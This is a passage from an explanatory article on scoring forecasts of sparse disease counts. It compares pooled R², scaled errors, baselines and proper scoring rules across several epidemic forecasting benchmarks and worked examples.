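| 100 and 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 and 1 | 0.96 | −1 | 0 |
| 100 and 20 | 0.91 | 0 | −361 |
| 50.5 and 50.5 | 0 | −24.5 | −2,450 |

Predicting 20 times too many cases in the town every week still gives a pooled R² of 0.91. A forecaster would get a pooled R² of zero by predicting 50.5 cases for both places, which no health department would do. If the variation within each place were partly predictable, a model that explained half the variance there would raise the pooled R² only from 0.98 to 0.99.

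A single large place can make pooled R² high. Syphilis in Japan averages 2.75 cases per prefecture-week, and Tokyo has recently had 26% of the notifications. If the other 46 prefectures shared the rest equally and every prefecture had Poisson counts around a constant mean, forecasting each prefecture's mean every week would give a pooled R² of 0.88.

The same arithmetic applies to periods. Hydrologists have studied it using the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which has the same formula as R². *The divide and measure nonconformity* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a river model scores 0.77 in one period and 0.75 in a second that contains a flood, but 0.80 over both. Pooling the periods doesn't change the errors, but it adds the difference between the periods' means to the denominator. The pooled score can therefore be higher than every period's score, but it can't be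 lower than the lowest one.

The simulations held the score for the lower flows at 0.5 and varied the score for the higher flows and the proportion of low-flow data. The pooled score exceeded the scores for both parts by the most when each part scored 0.5 and low flows made up 90% of the data. A sparse infection series has a similar shape, with many quiet weeks and a few outbreaks.

### Should large counts have more weight?

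There is an argument for giving outbreaks and large cities more weight, because most cases occur there. In the twelve-week example, two thirds of the cases occur in week 12. A 20% error in the city matters more to a ministry distributing vaccine across a country than a 200% error in the town, so a measure that treated the two places equally would serve the ministry badly.

This is a good reason to give large counts more weight, but squared error gives them far more than their share of the disease burden. The EHEC count of 216 makes up less than 0.5% of the cases in the panel but about 12% of the squared variation. Absolute error grows in proportion to the number of cases missed, so it fits this reasoning better, although it is biased towards low forecasts, which benefits "always 0".

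Squared error can also penalize an early warning more than a missed outbreak, though many health departments would rather have the early warning. Suppose a forecast is exactly right for the first ten weeks of the example, but predicts the eight-case outbreak for week 11 instead of week 12. It is off by eight cases in both weeks, and its R² is −1.21, far below the −0.10 for missing the outbreak altogether.

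The argument supports giving errors in the city heavy weight, but it doesn't justify pooling either. A forecast can also score a higher pooled R² by reflecting the difference in size between the city and the town, which the ministry already knows.

### Separate results by place, size and period

The most direct remedy is to calculate R² for each location, so that a forecast scores above zero only if it is more accurate than that location's own mean. In the example of the city and the town, this gives two zeros instead of 0.98. It works less well in very sparse places, where R² is undefined if the count never changes during the test period and can be very low if the count hardly changes. If a town has one case in a year and the forecast is 0.2 every week, R² is −1.73, even though the forecast is off by only 0.2 cases in 51 of the 52 weeks. Averaging that with a city's R² of 0.6 gives −0.57.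 It is safer to report the median across locations than the mean, along with the number of locations where R² is undefined.

Klotz and colleagues found the same problem across years. For a river in a dry region, a model scored above 0.7 over the whole test period but below zero in four of the years. Flow varied little in some years, so that year's mean was very hard to beat. When they divided every year's squared error by the variance of the training period, the scores varied less and the overall score fell between those of the best and worst years. They offer this version as a tool for thinking, not a replacement for the usual score. For infection counts, this version would help distinguish a year when the model got worse from one when counts varied little.

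One can still calculate a single R² for the whole country by dividing the sum of squared errors from all places by the sum of squared distances from each place's own mean, then subtracting the result from 1. This gives no credit for knowing which places are large, so the forecast of 100 and 1 scores zero. The city still has about 99% of the weight, which is why small places need separate results.

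Grouping places by size is more practical than listing hundreds of them. *Bayesian Deep Count Regression and Anomaly Detection* (Huang, Chen and Scott, 2026) takes this approach with weekly counts of political events, such as threats and armed clashes, from a database compiled from news reports. It reports results separately for sparse and dense series, and counts a series as sparse if at least 65% of its training counts were zero. The table shows the mean absolute error on a logarithmic scale, averaged over series, for three models on two sets of series. The models are a regression that selects a few predictors and two neural networks, TFT and TSMixer.

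| | Regression | TFT | TSMixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel–Palestine, dense | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.522 |
| Israel–Palestine, sparse | 0.354 | 0.263 | 0.241 |
| Russia–Ukraine, dense | 0.391 | 0.584 | 0.883 |
| Russia–Ukraine, sparse | 0.275 | 0.234 | 0.230 |

In both sets, the order of the three models for sparse series is the reverse of their order for dense series. One average over all series would have hidden this, and the winner would have depended on the mix of series. Averages over only the sparse series can also be misleading. The regression's error for sparse Israel–Palestine series has a standard deviation of 0.921 across series, more than twice its mean, so a few very bad series may be largely why it ranks last. Comparing the models' median errors would show whether this is the case.

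Separating results by period can also change a conclusion. Huang's model for the four Japanese diseases scored 0.6% to 1.0% better overall than a group of neural networks on every disease, but the networks did better in one period of one disease.

The groups have to come from information available before the test, such as population or past counts, as they did for the event data. Sorting weeks by the counts that later occurred distorts the score in a new way. If an evaluator scored only the outbreak week of the twelve-week example, a forecaster who predicted eight cases every week would get a perfect score.

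## Does comparing errors with a simple baseline solve the problem?

Even when researchers report errors separately for each place, an MAE of 0.5 cases a week is hard to interpret. It would be excellent for a city and useless for a village with one case every two years. One remedy is to divide the forecast's error by that of a simple baseline. Four common measures do this. With $\text{MAE}_b$ for the baseline's error over the test period and $T$ for the number of periods in the training data, they are

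$$\text{relative MAE}=\frac{\text{MAE}}{\text{MAE}_b},\qquad \text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{MAE}}{\text{MAE}_b},$$

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-1}|},\qquad \text{RMSSE}=\frac{\text{RMSE}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}}.$$

A relative MAE of 0.8 is the same as a skill of 20%. Skill can also use squared errors, and R² is then the skill against the mean of the test data. For a contest to forecast financial returns, the trading firm Jane Street replaced that mean with zero, a forecast that Minimize Regret notes is hard to beat.

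The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the forecast's mean absolute error by the average absolute change from one period to the next in the training data. This average is also the error that a one-step persistence forecast would have made on the training data. The root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) uses squared errors instead.

All four average the errors before dividing. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* rejects an older method that divides each error by the baseline's error in the same period. If two successive counts are equal, the persistence forecast has no error and the ratio is infinite or 0/0, which happens in five of the twelve weeks in the running example. MASE is defined as long as the count changes at least once in the training data.

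A persistence baseline also keeps a trend from inflating the score. On the steady 30-week climb described earlier, a forecast that repeats last week's count has an R² of 0.987 but, by definition, no skill against persistence. If cases rose at the same rate in the training data, its MASE is 1.

RMSSE also removes much of the reward for forecasting too low, because the mean minimizes squared error. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest to forecast 42,840 series of Walmart sales, many with long runs of zeros. The organizers chose a measure based on RMSSE so that forecasts close to the mean would score best.

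### Isolated cases and quiet training years

In the running example, "always 0" has an MAE of 1.00 and persistence has 1.33, so "always 0" has a skill of 25% relative to persistence. This is partly because zero forecasts tend to score well on MAE when data are sparse, and partly because persistence is wrong twice for every isolated case, first when it misses the case and again when it predicts a repeat the following week. Over the first 11 weeks, persistence's errors total 8 cases and those of "always 0" total 4, a skill of 50%. Skill falls to 25% over the full test only because the test ends in the outbreak week, before persistence wrongly predicts another eight cases.

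The scaled measures also depend on the training data. The table assumes a 52-week training year in which the district had cases in only one week, somewhere in the middle of the year.

| | "Always 0" | "Always 1" | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASE, one case in training | 25.5 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| MASE, 20 cases in that week | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| RMSSE, one case in training | 12.2 | 11.1 | 12.7 |
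| RMSSE, 20 cases in that week | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Skill against persistence, absolute error | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Skill against persistence, squared error | 8% | 24% | 0% |

With one isolated case in training, the count changes by 1 twice in 51 steps, so the average absolute change is 2/51, or 0.039. Dividing the MAE of 1.00 by this gives an MASE of about 25. With 20 cases, the average is 0.78 and the MASE is about 1.3, even though the forecasts and test data are the same in both rows. With no cases in training, the denominator is zero and the MASE is undefined. Software may hide this problem. For example, the *mean squared scaled error* page for the Python library aeon says that its RMSSE function returns a large number instead of infinity when the training series is flat.

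A low MASE can likewise come from an eventful training period. MASE compares a forecast's test errors with those of persistence on the training data, usually at a different horizon, so a value below 1 doesn't show that the forecast beat persistence over the test period. If the test year is much quieter than the training years, almost any sensible forecast will score below 1. On the steady climb of 10 cases a week, persistence four weeks ahead has an MASE of 4, although it would score 1 against persistence at the same horizon.

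Relative MAE avoids this mismatch because it scores the baseline on the same weeks and at the same horizon as the forecast. But it is undefined when the baseline has zero error, which happens with persistence in a district that has no cases during the test period or just before it. Adding up the errors of all districts before dividing solves this, but the large districts then dominate the result.

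### EpiCastBench

*EpiCastBench*, published in May 2026, shows how these measures behave on real epidemics. It compares 15 forecasting models on 40 datasets covering eight diseases, including COVID-19, dengue, influenza and measles. Each dataset has between 4 and 107 parallel series, usually regions of one country, with 60 to 2,088 observations per series. Up to 75% of the counts are zero. The models issue only point forecasts, at horizons of 7, 14 and 30 days for daily data; 4, 8 and 12 weeks for weekly data; and 6, 12 and 24 months for monthly data. Most settings stay at their defaults, so tuning might improve the forecasts.

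Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM clearly performed best. Both were pretrained on large collections of time series and can forecast a new series without further training. At the shortest horizon, their average ranks by MASE were 2.0 and 2.4 out of 15. The next best, a neural network called KAN, averaged 5.7. The naive forecast had the highest median error at every horizon, although the neural network N-BEATS had a worse average rank on short-term MASE (11.8 against 10.3).

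The pretrained models' lead was less consistent on small datasets with many zeros. The clearest case is COVID-19 in Chile, with 97 days of data and 71% zeros. At seven days, the neural network DeepAR had the lowest MASE (1.13), followed by the naive forecast (1.17), with Chronos-2 fourth (1.31) and TimesFM sixth (1.83). *EpiCastBench* also lists random forest, which averages many decision trees, among the models that beat the pretrained ones there, but it did so only on symmetric MAPE, where all 15 models scored between 156% and 191%. Its MAE was 8.2 cases a day, compared with 2.9 for Chronos-2. On larger sparse datasets, such as COVID-19 in China, the pretrained models kept a wide lead.

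*EpiCastBench* leaves out symmetric MAPE for Malaysian dengue. It also omits MASE for COVID-19 in Chile and Canada at the two longer horizons, because the values were unstable. It attributes the instability to zeros in the test period, but the denominator in its MASE formula comes from the training data. The more likely cause is therefore regions where the count hardly changed during training. This would also explain why the problem arose at longer horizons, because a 30-day test period leaves only 67 of Chile's 97 days for training. MASE is undefined for any region without cases in that time.

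*EpiCastBench* reports MASE values for Canada that show the same weakness. At seven days, N-BEATS had an MAE of 151 cases a day, less than half the naive forecast's 330, but its MASE was 1,112, compared with 6.5 for the naive forecast. A few nearly empty series could produce this reversal, because each figure is an average over 16 series. In a series with a single isolated case in 313 days of training, the average daily change is 0.006, so predicting one case a day too many gives an MASE of 156.

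### When the last value wins

Other researchers have found naive forecasts very hard to beat. *The persistence of simplicity* (Ferhane and Kies, 2026) forecasts cancer incidence one year ahead by country, sex and cancer type, using registry data from 1990 to 2017. The table shows four of the paper's seven methods on the test years 2016 and 2017, with errors in cases per 100,000 people.

| | MAE | RMSE | Symmetric MAPE | R² |
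|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's rate | 4.14 | 8.34 | 8.7% | 0.998 |
| Ridge regression | 4.50 | 8.96 | 34.1% | 0.998 |
| Neural network | 4.87 | 8.93 | 37.0% | 0.998 |
| Random forest | 5.02 | 12.13 | 8.4% | 0.995 |

The simple baseline, repeating last year's rate, had the lowest MAE and RMSE. Random forest had more than twice the baseline's squared error but still had an R² of 0.995, partly because the calculation pools common and rare cancers. Symmetric MAPE would have ranked random forest first.

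The results are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. The naive forecast was hard to beat, but ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its coefficients small, had a lower RMSE in tests on 2014–2015 and 2015–2016. In the 2015–2016 test, its squared error was 19% lower than the naive forecast's, and its MAE was slightly lower.

Ferhane and Kies attribute the last-value baseline's success to strong persistence. A country's cancer rate changes little in a year, and the models had at most 23 years of data to learn those changes from. An epidemic can double within weeks, so the last value goes out of date much sooner. The two studies' results therefore differ partly because they cover different diseases and forecast horizons. They also tested different models, and the cancer study included no large pretrained ones.

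There may also be a simpler reason. *EpiCastBench* describes its naive forecast as a repeat of the last observation, but the published errors don't fit that description. In the Czech COVID-19 data, the naive forecast was off by an average of 217 cases a day at the seven-day horizon, with an almost identical RMSE, so it missed by about the same amount each time. Chronos-2 was off by an average of 0.7. If daily cases had really dropped by 217 overnight, Chronos-2 could hardly have predicted it. It is much more likely that the last observed counts were already low and the "naive" forecast was the average over the whole pandemic. The Belgian and Swiss results show the same pattern. A long-run average is a weak baseline near the end of an epidemic, when counts are low, so the ranking is probably not much use for judging how the 14 other models compare with repeating the last value.

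Tests suggest that a true last-value forecast is a strong competitor in epidemics too. In *SPATIALEPIBENCH*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) compared it with 13 other methods on 11 datasets, mostly daily COVID-19 figures from the United States. They retrained each model every eight time steps and forecast up to four weeks ahead. Every method was less accurate than the last value in more than half of its forecasts. Even during outbreaks, when repeating an old count should fail, all but two methods did significantly worse than the last value because they predicted too few cases. For influenza, none beat the last value one week ahead, but some were slightly better at four weeks.

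On sparse counts, that "win rate" would be biased against the models. If counts follow a Poisson distribution with the amebiasis mean of 0.34 and are independent from week to week, two successive counts are equal 57% of the time, and persistence is exactly right in those weeks. A model that forecasts fractions of a case can therefore beat persistence in at most 43% of weeks, however good it is. The RMSE comparison does not have this problem, and almost all the methods did worse than the baseline there too.

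Lyu and colleagues also calculated RMSE without zeros and outliers, which improved many methods by 10% to 25% relative to the last-value baseline. They reason that zeros and outliers often come from reporting delays or other artefacts. For a rare disease, however, most zeros are real, and the outliers may be the outbreaks that a health department most wants to predict.

Their methods did not include Chronos-2 or TimesFM. Rerunning *EpiCastBench* with a true last-value forecast would show how much of the pretrained models' lead remains.

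### Which baseline is fair?

*Mind the Baseline* examines forecasts from COVID-19 and influenza hubs, where many teams predict the same figures. The share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on which of ten baselines the study used. None of the ten met all of the study's criteria for a good baseline.

For example, suppose weekly counts in a district are independent and follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.34. A forecaster who knows only this mean predicts 0.34 every week. The table shows the expected errors of the baselines and the forecaster's skill against each.

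| Baseline | MAE | Mean squared error | Skill, absolute error | Skill, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.34 | 0.46 | −42% | 25% |
| Persistence | 0.51 | 0.68 | 5% | 50% |
| Same week last year | 0.51 | 0.68 | 5% | 50% |
| Long-run average | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0% | 0% |

The same forecast's skill ranges from −42% to 50%, though it contains no information about timing. A model with 50% less squared error than persistence may therefore have learned only the average. Persistence is much harder to beat when counts rise and fall smoothly, as in the Jiangxi influenza data.

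When most counts are zero, a forecast of all zeros is the baseline to beat on MAE, and a model that does worse than it on both MAE and squared error is probably of no use. Comparison with the long-run average of the training data shows whether a model adds any information beyond the usual level. Comparison with persistence, which repeats the latest count, shows whether the model improves on that count.

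Using the count from the same week last year as the baseline accounts for seasonality, but that single count is as noisy as the one it predicts. If counts are Poisson and the seasonal pattern is stable, averaging that week over the past $k$ years gives an expected squared error of $\mu(1+1/k)$, where $\mu$ is the expected count for that week. Averaging five years instead of using one therefore cuts the expected squared error by 40%, from $2\mu$ to $1.2\mu$.

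Keyel and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Better null models for assessing predictive accuracy of disease models*, compared ten baselines on yearly counts of severe West Nile virus disease in US counties. In the 1,880 counties with cases in ten years or fewer, "always absent", which forecasts zero cases, tied for best with a negative binomial distribution fitted to each county's past counts. Repeating the previous year's count was not the best baseline in any of the 18 test years. Their score equals absolute error when the forecast is a single number, which favors "always absent". They recommend using several baselines and add that recent counts would be more useful in data with a strong trend.

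Baselines built from past years can perform poorly when the current year is unusual. In *A real-time forecasting and estimating system of West Nile virus*, a negative binomial model based on earlier years did well in weeks of 2023 that resembled those years, but poorly during Colorado's unusually early and large outbreak. Almost any model that reacts to current cases could beat such a baseline in an outbreak year but might lose to it in an ordinary one.

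The strength of a baseline also depends on how finely the data are divided. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, studied 67 months of business from 1,887 customers of an online marketplace. The company's existing forecast ranked second of 19 methods for the market total but 23rd of 25 for individual customers, and its rank worsened with every finer split. Likewise, a baseline that is hard to beat for a country's total may be weak for its districts.

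The most demanding of the simple baselines is a count regression, which combines the average level, the season and the latest count. For weekly data, one version is

$$\log\mu_t=a+b\log(1+y_{t-1})+c\sin\frac{2\pi t}{52}+d\cos\frac{2\pi t}{52},$$

with a negative binomial distribution around the expected count $\mu_t$. It has only five parameters, including the spread, and a researcher can fit it in seconds. If a large neural network can't beat it, the extra complexity has gained nothing.

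A regression of this kind is also the right baseline for testing whether new data, such as web searches or wastewater measurements, improve a forecast. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* advises fitting the same model with and without the new indicator. The difference in error then measures what the indicator adds, whereas a comparison with persistence would also include any improvement from the model's use of past cases.

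When scientists know how a disease spreads, a simple transmission model can be an even stronger baseline. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested 24 models on forecasting a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people and provided the transmission probability and average infectious period. Nineteen models beat a baseline built from the changes in other simulated epidemics, but only seven beat a standard calculation of how many people would be susceptible, infectious and recovered, even though it ignores chance.

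Changing the baseline can lower every model's skill score without changing their ranking. This happened in *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts that account for interventions, where every model had much lower skill against linear regression than against the last value. If researchers add up all errors before dividing, the ranking can't change, because each model's total is divided by the same baseline total.

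Calculating a ratio for each district and then averaging the ratios can make the ranking of models depend on the baseline. Suppose model A has errors of 1 case in one district and 5 in another, while model B has errors of 2 in both. Against a baseline with errors of 1 and 5, the average relative MAE is 1.0 for A and 1.2 for B, so A ranks first. Against a baseline with an error of 4 in both districts, it is 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B, so B ranks first. A geometric mean of the ratios would rank B first in both cases, but it becomes zero or undefined if a model or the baseline has no error in some district, which is common where there are very few cases.

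## How are forecasts scored when they give a probability for every count?

A point forecast doesn't show how likely an outbreak is. Suppose one forecaster issues a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1 for every week of the twelve-week example, and another issues a negative binomial distribution with the same mean and a size of 0.3. If only the means are scored, both forecasts are "always 1", with an RMSE of 2.20 and an R² of 0. But the Poisson forecaster puts the chance of eight or more cases in a week at about 1 in 100,000, while the negative binomial forecaster puts it at 1 in 46.

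A scoring rule can distinguish them because it compares the whole predictive distribution with the count that occurred. All the scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

### Proper and improper scores

Some reasonable-looking rules reward a forecaster for misstating the chances. Suppose a forecaster knows that a prefecture has a 22% chance of reporting at least one amebiasis case next week, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if there is a case, 0 if there isn't). The expected penalty is 0.34 for stating 22% but 0.22 for stating 0%, so this rule has the same "always 0" problem, now with probabilities.

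Squaring the difference solves this problem and gives the Brier score. Its expected value is 0.17 for stating 22% and 0.22 for stating 0%, and no other probability gives a lower expected score than 22%. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (Held and Meyer, 2018) therefore recommends the Brier score for yes-or-no events and advises against the absolute difference.

A score is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting a distribution other than the one they believe. It is strictly proper if they would expect a worse score from any other distribution. Propriety also matters when researchers use a score to choose between models, because an improper score can rank a wrong distribution above the right one even with unlimited data.

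For several years, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention scored its FluSight influenza forecasting competitions with a rule that could reward forecasters for overstating their certainty. The rule gave credit for probability placed near the outcome as well as on it. In *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, Bracher (2019) gives the example of a forecaster who thinks the season is equally likely to peak in week 3, 4 or 5. With a tolerance of one week, reporting those equal chances has an expected penalty of 0.27, while claiming to be certain of week 4 has a penalty of zero whichever of those weeks turns out to be the peak.

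Bracher then altered real forecasts from a leading team, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, to exploit the rule. The average penalty fell for all seven quantities in the 2016/17 competition, including from 0.30 to 0.19 for one-week-ahead influenza activity. The altered distributions had spikes with gaps between them, so they would have been little use to a health department. Bracher strongly doubts that any team did this on purpose, but notes that teams that tune their models to the score could do it without noticing.

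The organizers wanted to measure accuracy that matters in practice, and a tolerance makes a score easier to explain. But when counts are sparse, a tolerance of one case covers most of the data. In the example, a forecaster who claimed to be certain of exactly one case every week would score perfectly in 11 of the 12 weeks.

### The logarithmic score

Let $p_k$ be the forecast probability of $k$ cases and $y$ the count that occurs. The logarithmic score is

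$$\text{LS}=-\ln p_y.$$

The logarithmic score is strictly proper and depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to the observed count. In a week without cases the score is $-\ln p_0$, so a forecast that gave a 64% chance of no cases receives a penalty of 0.44. If the forecast gave the observed count zero probability, the penalty is infinite. In the example, the "Always 0" forecast has a perfect score of 0 in eight weeks and an infinite penalty in the other four.

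Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) write in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that FluSight limited the penalty to 10 to avoid an infinite average, and that this makes the score improper. Any probability below $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000, gets the same penalty as a probability of zero, so a forecaster can move such small probabilities from rare counts to likelier ones without increasing the penalty if a rare count occurs.

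This matters in practice when counts have heavy tails. Suppose a district has a 99% chance of no cases and a 1% chance of an outbreak, which is equally likely to be any size from 1 to 1,000. Each size has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so its penalty would be 11.5, which the limit reduces to 10. A forecaster who reports these probabilities has an expected penalty of 0.110, compared with 0.100 for declaring an outbreak impossible. Because of the limit, the forecaster scores better by ruling out the risk that the health department wants to know about.

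Adjusting the limit slightly wouldn't make the truncated score strictly proper. Strimmer Lab's *Evaluation* describes the logarithmic score as the only strictly proper score that depends solely on the probability of the observed outcome, and the truncated score also depends solely on that probability.

To avoid an infinite penalty, it is better to change the forecast than the score. A forecaster can give 99% weight to the original distribution and 1% to a much broader one, which worsens the score by at most about 0.01 in any week. Mixing "always 0" with the negative binomial distribution above in this way gives a mean score of 2.50 over the twelve weeks, still worse than the Poisson forecast's 1.94.

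Simulated forecasts need care for the same reason. Many epidemic models produce hundreds or thousands of simulated counts instead of a formula, and if none of them equals the observed count, the estimated probability of that count is zero. The negative binomial forecast gives eight cases a probability of 0.6%, but 100 simulations from it would include no eights about 54% of the time. Held and Meyer suggest averaging the probability distributions from which the model draws its counts, instead of tallying the draws. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely used software package that doesn't calculate the logarithmic score for simulated counts, because the usual smoothing method may not suit whole numbers.

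### Scores that take account of distance

The ranked probability score (RPS) is the form that the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes for counts. Let $F(k)$ be the forecast probability of at most $k$ cases. Then

$$\text{RPS}=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\big(F(k)-\mathbf 1(y\le k)\big)^2,$$

where $\mathbf 1(y\le k)$ is 1 if at most $k$ cases occurred and 0 otherwise. Each term is a Brier score for the question of whether there will be at most $k$ cases. In a week with no cases, the score is the sum of $(1-F(k))^2$, so it depends on how much probability the forecast gave to one or more cases, two or more cases, and so on. The RPS is always finite for a forecast with a finite mean, and it is in units of cases. For a point forecast it equals the absolute error.

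Under MAE, "always 0" scores much better than forecasting the true mean. The ranked probability score (RPS) removes this advantage. If weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution with the amebiasis mean of 0.34, "always 0" has an expected RPS of 0.34. A forecaster who reports the true distribution has an expected RPS of 0.25, which is 25% lower, and lower is better.

The Dawid–Sebastiani score (DSS) needs only the forecast's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. In the version for counts on RDocumentation, it is

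$$\text{DSS}=\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2+2\ln\sigma.$$

The squared term penalizes a count that is many standard deviations from the mean, and the logarithm penalizes a wide forecast. The "always 0" forecast has a standard deviation of zero, so its score is undefined. R-universe's *Prediction scores* explains that the DSS comes from the logarithmic score of a normal distribution. It remains proper for other distributions, but not strictly proper. Skewness affects it, and sparse counts are always skewed. The DSS also doesn't use the forecast's probability of zero. In a week without cases, the Poisson forecast therefore scores 1.00 and the negative binomial 1.70, although the negative binomial gave that outcome a 64% chance and the Poisson only 37%.

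The weighted interval score (WIS) is for forecasts that consist of a set of quantiles. If $q_k$ is the forecast quantile at level $\tau_k$ and there are $K$ levels, then

$$\text{WIS}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}2\,\big(\mathbf 1(y\le q_k)-\tau_k\big)(q_k-y).$$

With many evenly spaced levels, the WIS approaches the CRPS. Bracher and colleagues also write it as a weighted average of the absolute error of the median and the scores of several prediction intervals. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the count with probability $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

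$$\text{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,0).$$

The negative binomial forecast's 95% interval runs from 0 to 7 cases, and the Poisson forecast's runs from 0 to 3. In a week with no cases, their interval scores equal their widths, 7 and 3. In a week with eight cases, the wider interval scores 7 + 40 × 1 = 47 and the narrower one scores 3 + 40 × 5 = 203.

Quantiles are a coarse summary of a forecast when counts are sparse. Huang used nine levels for the Japanese diseases: 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%. Suppose one forecaster gives a 26% chance of a single case, another gives 49%, and both rule out larger counts. At Huang's levels, both have a quantile of 0 up to the median and 1 above it, so their WIS is identical whatever happens. In a week without cases, the RPS would be 0.07 for the first and 0.24 for the second. The COVID-19 Forecast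 Hubs collect 23 levels, which would distinguish 26% from 49% but not 26% from 29%.

Some models also produce negative quantiles. *EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) forecasts hospital admissions in Virginia and calculates every quantile from a normal distribution. With a mean of 1 and the variance of the negative binomial forecast, this method would put the 2.5% quantile at about −3 cases. Raising negative quantiles to zero always improves the WIS, since a count can't be negative.

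### Scores for the twelve-week example

The table gives each forecast's score in weeks with 0, 1, 2 and 8 cases, followed by its mean over all 12 weeks. The WIS uses Huang's nine levels.

| | 0 cases (8 weeks) | 1 case (2 weeks) | 2 cases (1 week) | 8 cases (1 week) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, "always 0" | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Logarithmic, Poisson | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 11.60 | 1.94 |
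| Logarithmic, negative binomial | 0.44 | 1.91 | 2.60 | 5.10 | 1.25 |
| RPS, "always 0" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1.00 |
| RPS, Poisson | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 6.48 | 0.95 |
| RPS, negative binomial | 0.20 | 0.49 | 1.08 | 6.32 | 0.83 |
| DSS, Poisson | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 49.00 | 4.83 |
| DSS, negative binomial | 1.70 | 1.47 | 1.70 | 12.77 | 2.58 |
| WIS, "always 0" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1.00 |
| WIS, Poisson | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 5.87 | 0.76 |
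| WIS, negative binomial | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 4.66 | 0.64 |

All four scores rank the negative binomial above the Poisson, but for different reasons. In week 12, the negative binomial gave the observed count of eight cases more than 600 times the probability that the Poisson did. The logarithmic penalty that week was 5.10 for the negative binomial and 11.60 for the Poisson, which accounts for most of the gap between their logarithmic scores. Their RPS values for that week differ by only 2%. The negative binomial has the better RPS overall because it gave a higher probability to zero cases in the eight quiet weeks.

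Propriety also doesn't guarantee that a probabilistic forecast will beat "always 0" on a given set of data. Without week 12, the mean RPS is 0.36 for "always 0", 0.45 for the Poisson and 0.33 for the negative binomial. The Poisson forecast scores worse than "always 0" because its mean of 1 is far too high for those 11 weeks.

### How severely to penalize one bad miss

Bracher and colleagues acknowledge that the CRPS may seem lenient when a forecast gives almost no chance to what then happens, but they defend it with an example about hospital beds. One forecast has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, the other has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread, and the hospital turns out to need 190 beds. The wider forecast has a slightly better logarithmic score (9.37 against 9.69, where lower is better) because it gave 190 a higher probability. The narrower one has a better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where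 lower is also better) because its quantiles were closer to 190. The narrower forecast was more useful, since a manager who planned for the 95% quantile would have prepared 128 beds with it and 118 with the wider one.

That is convincing when the decision is how many beds to prepare. For a rare disease, the decision is often whether to prepare for an outbreak at all, and the RPS barely separates a forecaster who gave an outbreak a 1-in-46 chance from one who called it practically impossible. Bracher and colleagues say the logarithmic score may be more appropriate if a single misguided forecast has severe consequences. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, suggests always including the logarithmic score, because transforming the data can change how other scores rank forecasts.

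Held and Meyer recommend reporting several scores, and one of their examples shows why. They forecast influenza-like illness in Switzerland up to 30 weeks ahead for four seasons. A negative binomial time-series model called *glarma* had the lowest RMSE, 5,558 cases against 6,527 for a forecast based on the same calendar weeks of earlier years. But it had the worst DSS, 19.61 against 15.99 for the historical forecast, because its predictive distributions were far too wide. The historical forecast also had the best logarithmic score.

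### Measles in the German states

Lu and Meyer applied these scores to sparse measles counts from the 16 German states. They compared nine models' forecasts of the next two-week period throughout the last four years of their data. The table shows six of the models, and its RMSEs are the square roots of the published mean squared errors.

| Model | Logarithmic | RPS | DSS | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
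| Poisson | 1.71 | 1.20 | 3.24 | 4.21 |
| Negative binomial | 1.36 | 1.22 | 1.88 | 3.99 |
| Negative binomial with state effects | 1.35 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 3.98 |
| Zero-inflated | 1.36 | 1.18 | 1.85 | 3.93 |
| Zero-inflated with state effects | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.82 | 4.15 |
| Zero-inflated with state effects and seasonal zeros | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.82 | 4.25 |

All nine models had an RMSE near 4 cases, so by that measure the Poisson model looks about as good as the rest. The last model in the table has the worst RMSE but is second best by the other three scores. The RMSE ranking is also fragile, because a single miss of 66 cases among the 1,664 forecasts would add as much to a model's mean squared error as the difference between the best and worst models.

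The best zero-inflated model beat the Poisson model by 0.38 on the logarithmic score, which means it gave the observed counts about 46% more probability, as a geometric average. Its advantage over the plain negative binomial model was 0.03, or about 3% more probability. Allowing for overdispersion therefore seems to have mattered much more than allowing for extra zeros, although the negative binomial models also treated vaccination and seasonality differently.

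The best model's advantage in logarithmic score was statistically significant against every model except the last one in the table (p = 0.06). Lu and Meyer calculated these p-values with permutation tests. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues warn that such tests may give p-values that are too small, because forecast errors in neighbouring periods tend to be correlated.

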